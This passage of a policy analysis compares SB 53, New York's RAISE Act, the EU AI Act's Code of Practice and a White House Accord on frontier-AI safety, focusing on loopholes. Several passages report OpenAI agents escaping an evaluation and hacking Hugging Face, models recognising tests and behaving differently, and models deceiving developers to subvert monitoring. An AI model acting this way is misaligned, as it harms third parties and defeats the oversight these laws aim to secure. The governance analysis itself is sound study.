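*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest defence of this design. It starts from the dilemma that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they understand a fast-moving technology, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own practices, government bodies verify the disclosures, and later laws can draw on the results. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be.

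The argument is good when applied to rules, because nobody yet had a reliable test for dangers such as long-range autonomy. Consistency also has some value. Before 2026, a developer could ignore its own policy and face only criticism, but critics can now take that policy to the Attorney General.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. The legislature removed independent safety audits from the bill before passing it, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Without audits, the state has to rely on what companies send, what employees report and what its own investigators can find. *Trust but Verify* urges California to build its capacity for evaluation and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

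Disclosure rules can make a company reveal a secret, but Rost argues that they work less well when a model recognises a test and behaves differently, because the company may then publish misleading results in good faith. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the results of their assessments, but it doesn't require them to show that the model failed to recognise the tests.

Several people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, joined the California office that receives incident reports. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but it would be good to hear it from more people who don't work for a developer.

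### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to publish changes within 30 days, described earlier, therefore goes no further than the law already requires.

SB 53 leaves unclear which version of its framework binds a company between changing it and publishing the change. Suppose a developer weakens a safeguard on 1 March, deploys a model on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. The state could argue that the old text still applied on 2 March, because the duty is to comply with a framework that the company has published. The company would reply that this reading makes the 30-day window for publishing changes pointless. Requiring a notice period before weaker terms take effect would resolve the dispute.

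### Incidents that nobody has to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each of the definition's four parts leaves out something a regulator would probably want to know.

| What a developer must report | What it can leave out |
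|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to model weights, and this results in death or bodily injury | A theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An incident too small to count as a catastrophe |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | A model that escapes and breaks into computers without injuring anyone |
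| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it |

The first row is the strangest, because a theft need not be reported until someone is killed or injured. A drafter could fix this by deleting the words about death and injury.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last row could apply. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped while nobody was watching. OpenAI might also argue that the attack began in an evaluation, though it designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception.

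California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks the omission was a mistake. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

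From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed. Because the definition is so narrow, the report could be very short, and readers might wrongly take that as good news.

### Employees and internal use

SB 53 gives the state a way to learn about models that the public can't reach. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. They are confidential, and the office has no explicit duty to respond to them.

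The second way is through employees. A developer can't prevent or punish a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports such a danger doesn't have to identify a violation, so a safety engineer could report eight months of risky internal use even if the company's framework allowed it.

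If the company then punishes the employee, the employee must show in court that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

But the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who knew when colleagues started using an untested model might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report violations. A drafter could close this gap by removing the job description.

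Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for any later investigation.

### Penalties and enforcement in California

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so omitting the risk summaries for three models might be one violation or three.

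Under California's unfair competition law, a court can order a company to change its conduct and give up profits, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for a monetary penalty. The older law's own penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it filed under the unfair competition law and public nuisance law.

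The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has prepared for more cases. Cease and colleagues reported in November 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

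In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised. This allegation might be a simpler test of SB 53 than the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an investigator can check whether and when OpenAI published the assessments without deciding how autonomous a model is. Deciding whether OpenAI made the promise in a document that SB 53 covers would be harder.

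### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law began differently from California's but ended up close to it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks. So the company again writes the detailed duty and has a reason to write it loosely.

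The most important difference is who can add to that duty. The amended Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Suppose most developers promise in their frameworks to assess models "periodically". California would probably have to pass another law to set a minimum interval, while New York's department might be able to set one by regulation. The department could perhaps also define what counts as a substantial modification. Any rule would have to stay within its statutory powers, and developers might challenge it in court.

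The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has dealt with companies that keep to the letter of a rule. It has much less experience with frontier AI. It could also use its powers to weaken duties, or not use them at all.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's 15 days, so a company that operates in both states will probably have to meet New York's.

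The RAISE Act has the same penalty cap of $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. "Operating" may well cover internal use, but a developer that runs its unreleased models on computers in another state could argue that the law doesn't cover those models until it offers them to New Yorkers.

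The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. Illinois has followed the same pattern and added annual audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The similarity makes compliance cheaper, and three authorities are less likely than one to overlook a breach. But one vague document may satisfy all three laws if they each let a company choose its own wording.

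### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU imposes some duties on companies directly instead of letting them write all their own. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

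A developer that describes a useless approach to a risk may have complied with that part of SB 53, but it hasn't mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires. However, words such as "mitigate" and "adequate" are principles, and the provider needs to know how much is enough.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is meant to answer that. A company that signs has to follow a sequence of steps for each model.

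1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. It compares the result with criteria that it set in advance, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back.
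5. It explains all this in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally before it puts the model on the market.

The fourth step is a duty to stop, which SB 53 lacks. It applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. The company still writes the criteria for what is acceptable, but it has to justify them in writing, including any absurdly high limits, to the AI Office, which has the power to punish it.

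Signatories must also appoint independent outside evaluators in many cases. A company can skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable because so few people can do the work, but a company could make its search fail by offering too little money or access.

The Code handles stolen weights better than SB 53. Signatories must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. They must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of an updated framework within five business days, while a Californian developer has 30 days to publish its changes. The public sees less in Europe because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps control the risks.

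The chapter's introduction also calls for a purposive interpretation, because AI changes so quickly. A company that followed the wording but left a systemic risk uncontrolled would therefore have a weaker defence than under a text with no stated purpose.

When the Code appeared in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must show another adequate way of complying with the Act and may face more questions from the AI Office, but it doesn't have to follow the Code's specific steps.

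The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California.

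These are the strongest powers in any of the texts, but four months is too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them. The British accounting panel also had broad powers, and after ten years it had never taken a case to court.

The main gap is models that stay inside the company. The Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market. Its preamble exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Code imposes duties during development, but these help much less with a model that the company plans to keep for its own research, or to launch only outside Europe, than with one it intends to sell in Europe.

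### The White House Accord

The September 2026 Accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
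2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This is better designed than its reputation suggests. It covers training, so a company can't avoid it by delaying a release, and it puts duties on the company's structure. The first layer includes something close to an outcome duty. It also covers Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code.

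The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a first set. Stan lists five commitments. The last column of the table below shows how a company could meet each one without making anything safer, though nobody has shown that any signatory intends to do this.

| Deadline | Commitment | How a company could comply only literally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename a team it already has |
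| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow review |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Announce distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Set the minimum very low |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Aim to, and not hold it |

Companies have to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but the audits have no deadline. The promise about hacking has also become more modest. In September, companies were to ensure that models didn't hack. Now they have until 31 December to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" to prevent hacking, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That may just be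 a sensible first step, since a company needs controls before it can ensure anything, but it is also a much easier requirement to meet.

Supporters see the Accord as companies taking responsibility. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said so on X, and Basu quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "Safety is how trust is earned." Its speed is a stronger argument for it. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which a later law could adopt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the Accord only "a start".

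Critics mainly object that nobody outside the companies decides what the layers must contain. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The pact creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) makes the same point about the third layer. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore assess them, or leave the biggest risks out of its review and still issue a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent check on the auditors' work.

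Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and could gain customers if the rules favoured accredited firms. Her description of the text is still accurate, and the evidence from Gujarat supports her concern about letting clients choose their auditors. It supports her remedy less well, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too.

The Accord carries no penalty, but a company that lies about its compliance could still break other laws. If a signatory falsely claimed to have working controls against catastrophic cyber risks, California might treat the claim as a misleading statement under SB 53. The legal risk comes from making the claim, so a company that promises and announces little faces almost none.

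### Federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act when OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which the federal framework would codify recent and pending state laws. If Congress did that with SB 53, developers across the country would have to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, and the gaps in SB 53's definition of an incident might become national. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, so much would depend on the details of the federal law. A federal law that copied California's text and displaced New York's could remove the one state regulator with broad powers to make rules.

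The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government, not the developer, decide what to test. The Department of Energy would run a compulsory testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer couldn't deploy a model without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But the ban applies to deployment, so a company would again have some freedom to use a model before anyone outside had examined it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

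### The four texts compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect targeted | Catastrophes above a fixed size | Much the same as SB 53 | Systemic risks, including four named ones | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment and hacking by models |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The same size tests, for models with a link to New York | Models on the EU market, usually above 10^25 operations | Six companies |
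| Who writes the detail? | The developer | The developer, plus any state rules | The Act and Code, with the developer setting its risk criteria | The companies |
| Who interprets it? | The developer, then a court | The developer, the department and the courts | The developer, the Commission, then the EU's courts | The companies |
| Who checks? | The Attorney General, with reports from companies and employees | The department and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards |
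| Who may amend it? | The developer can change its framework and publish within 30 days | The developer, within any state rules | The developer can change its framework but must send it to the AI Office | The companies and the White House |
| Maximum cost of failure | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal | None |
| **Easiest substitute** | A vaguer framework | A vaguer framework, until the department makes rules | Internal use of a model that isn't for the EU market | A friendly auditor with a narrow task |

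The substitutes differ in cost. Rewriting a framework costs a developer almost nothing, and under SB 53 the developer doesn't need anyone's permission. Hiring a lenient auditor costs little more and may even reduce the audit fee. Keeping a model out of Europe is expensive if the company wants to sell it there, but costs nothing if the company never meant to sell the model.

Each text would need a different repair. California could set minimum content for a few of the ten subjects, beginning with how often a developer must test the models its staff use. New York's department could try to do the same by regulation once the state's law takes effect. The EU would have to extend the Act's duties to powerful models that a provider uses only internally, which would probably require an amendment. The Accord's signatories could repair the Accord before the end of December by publishing what their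 auditors are allowed to see and letting someone else choose those auditors.
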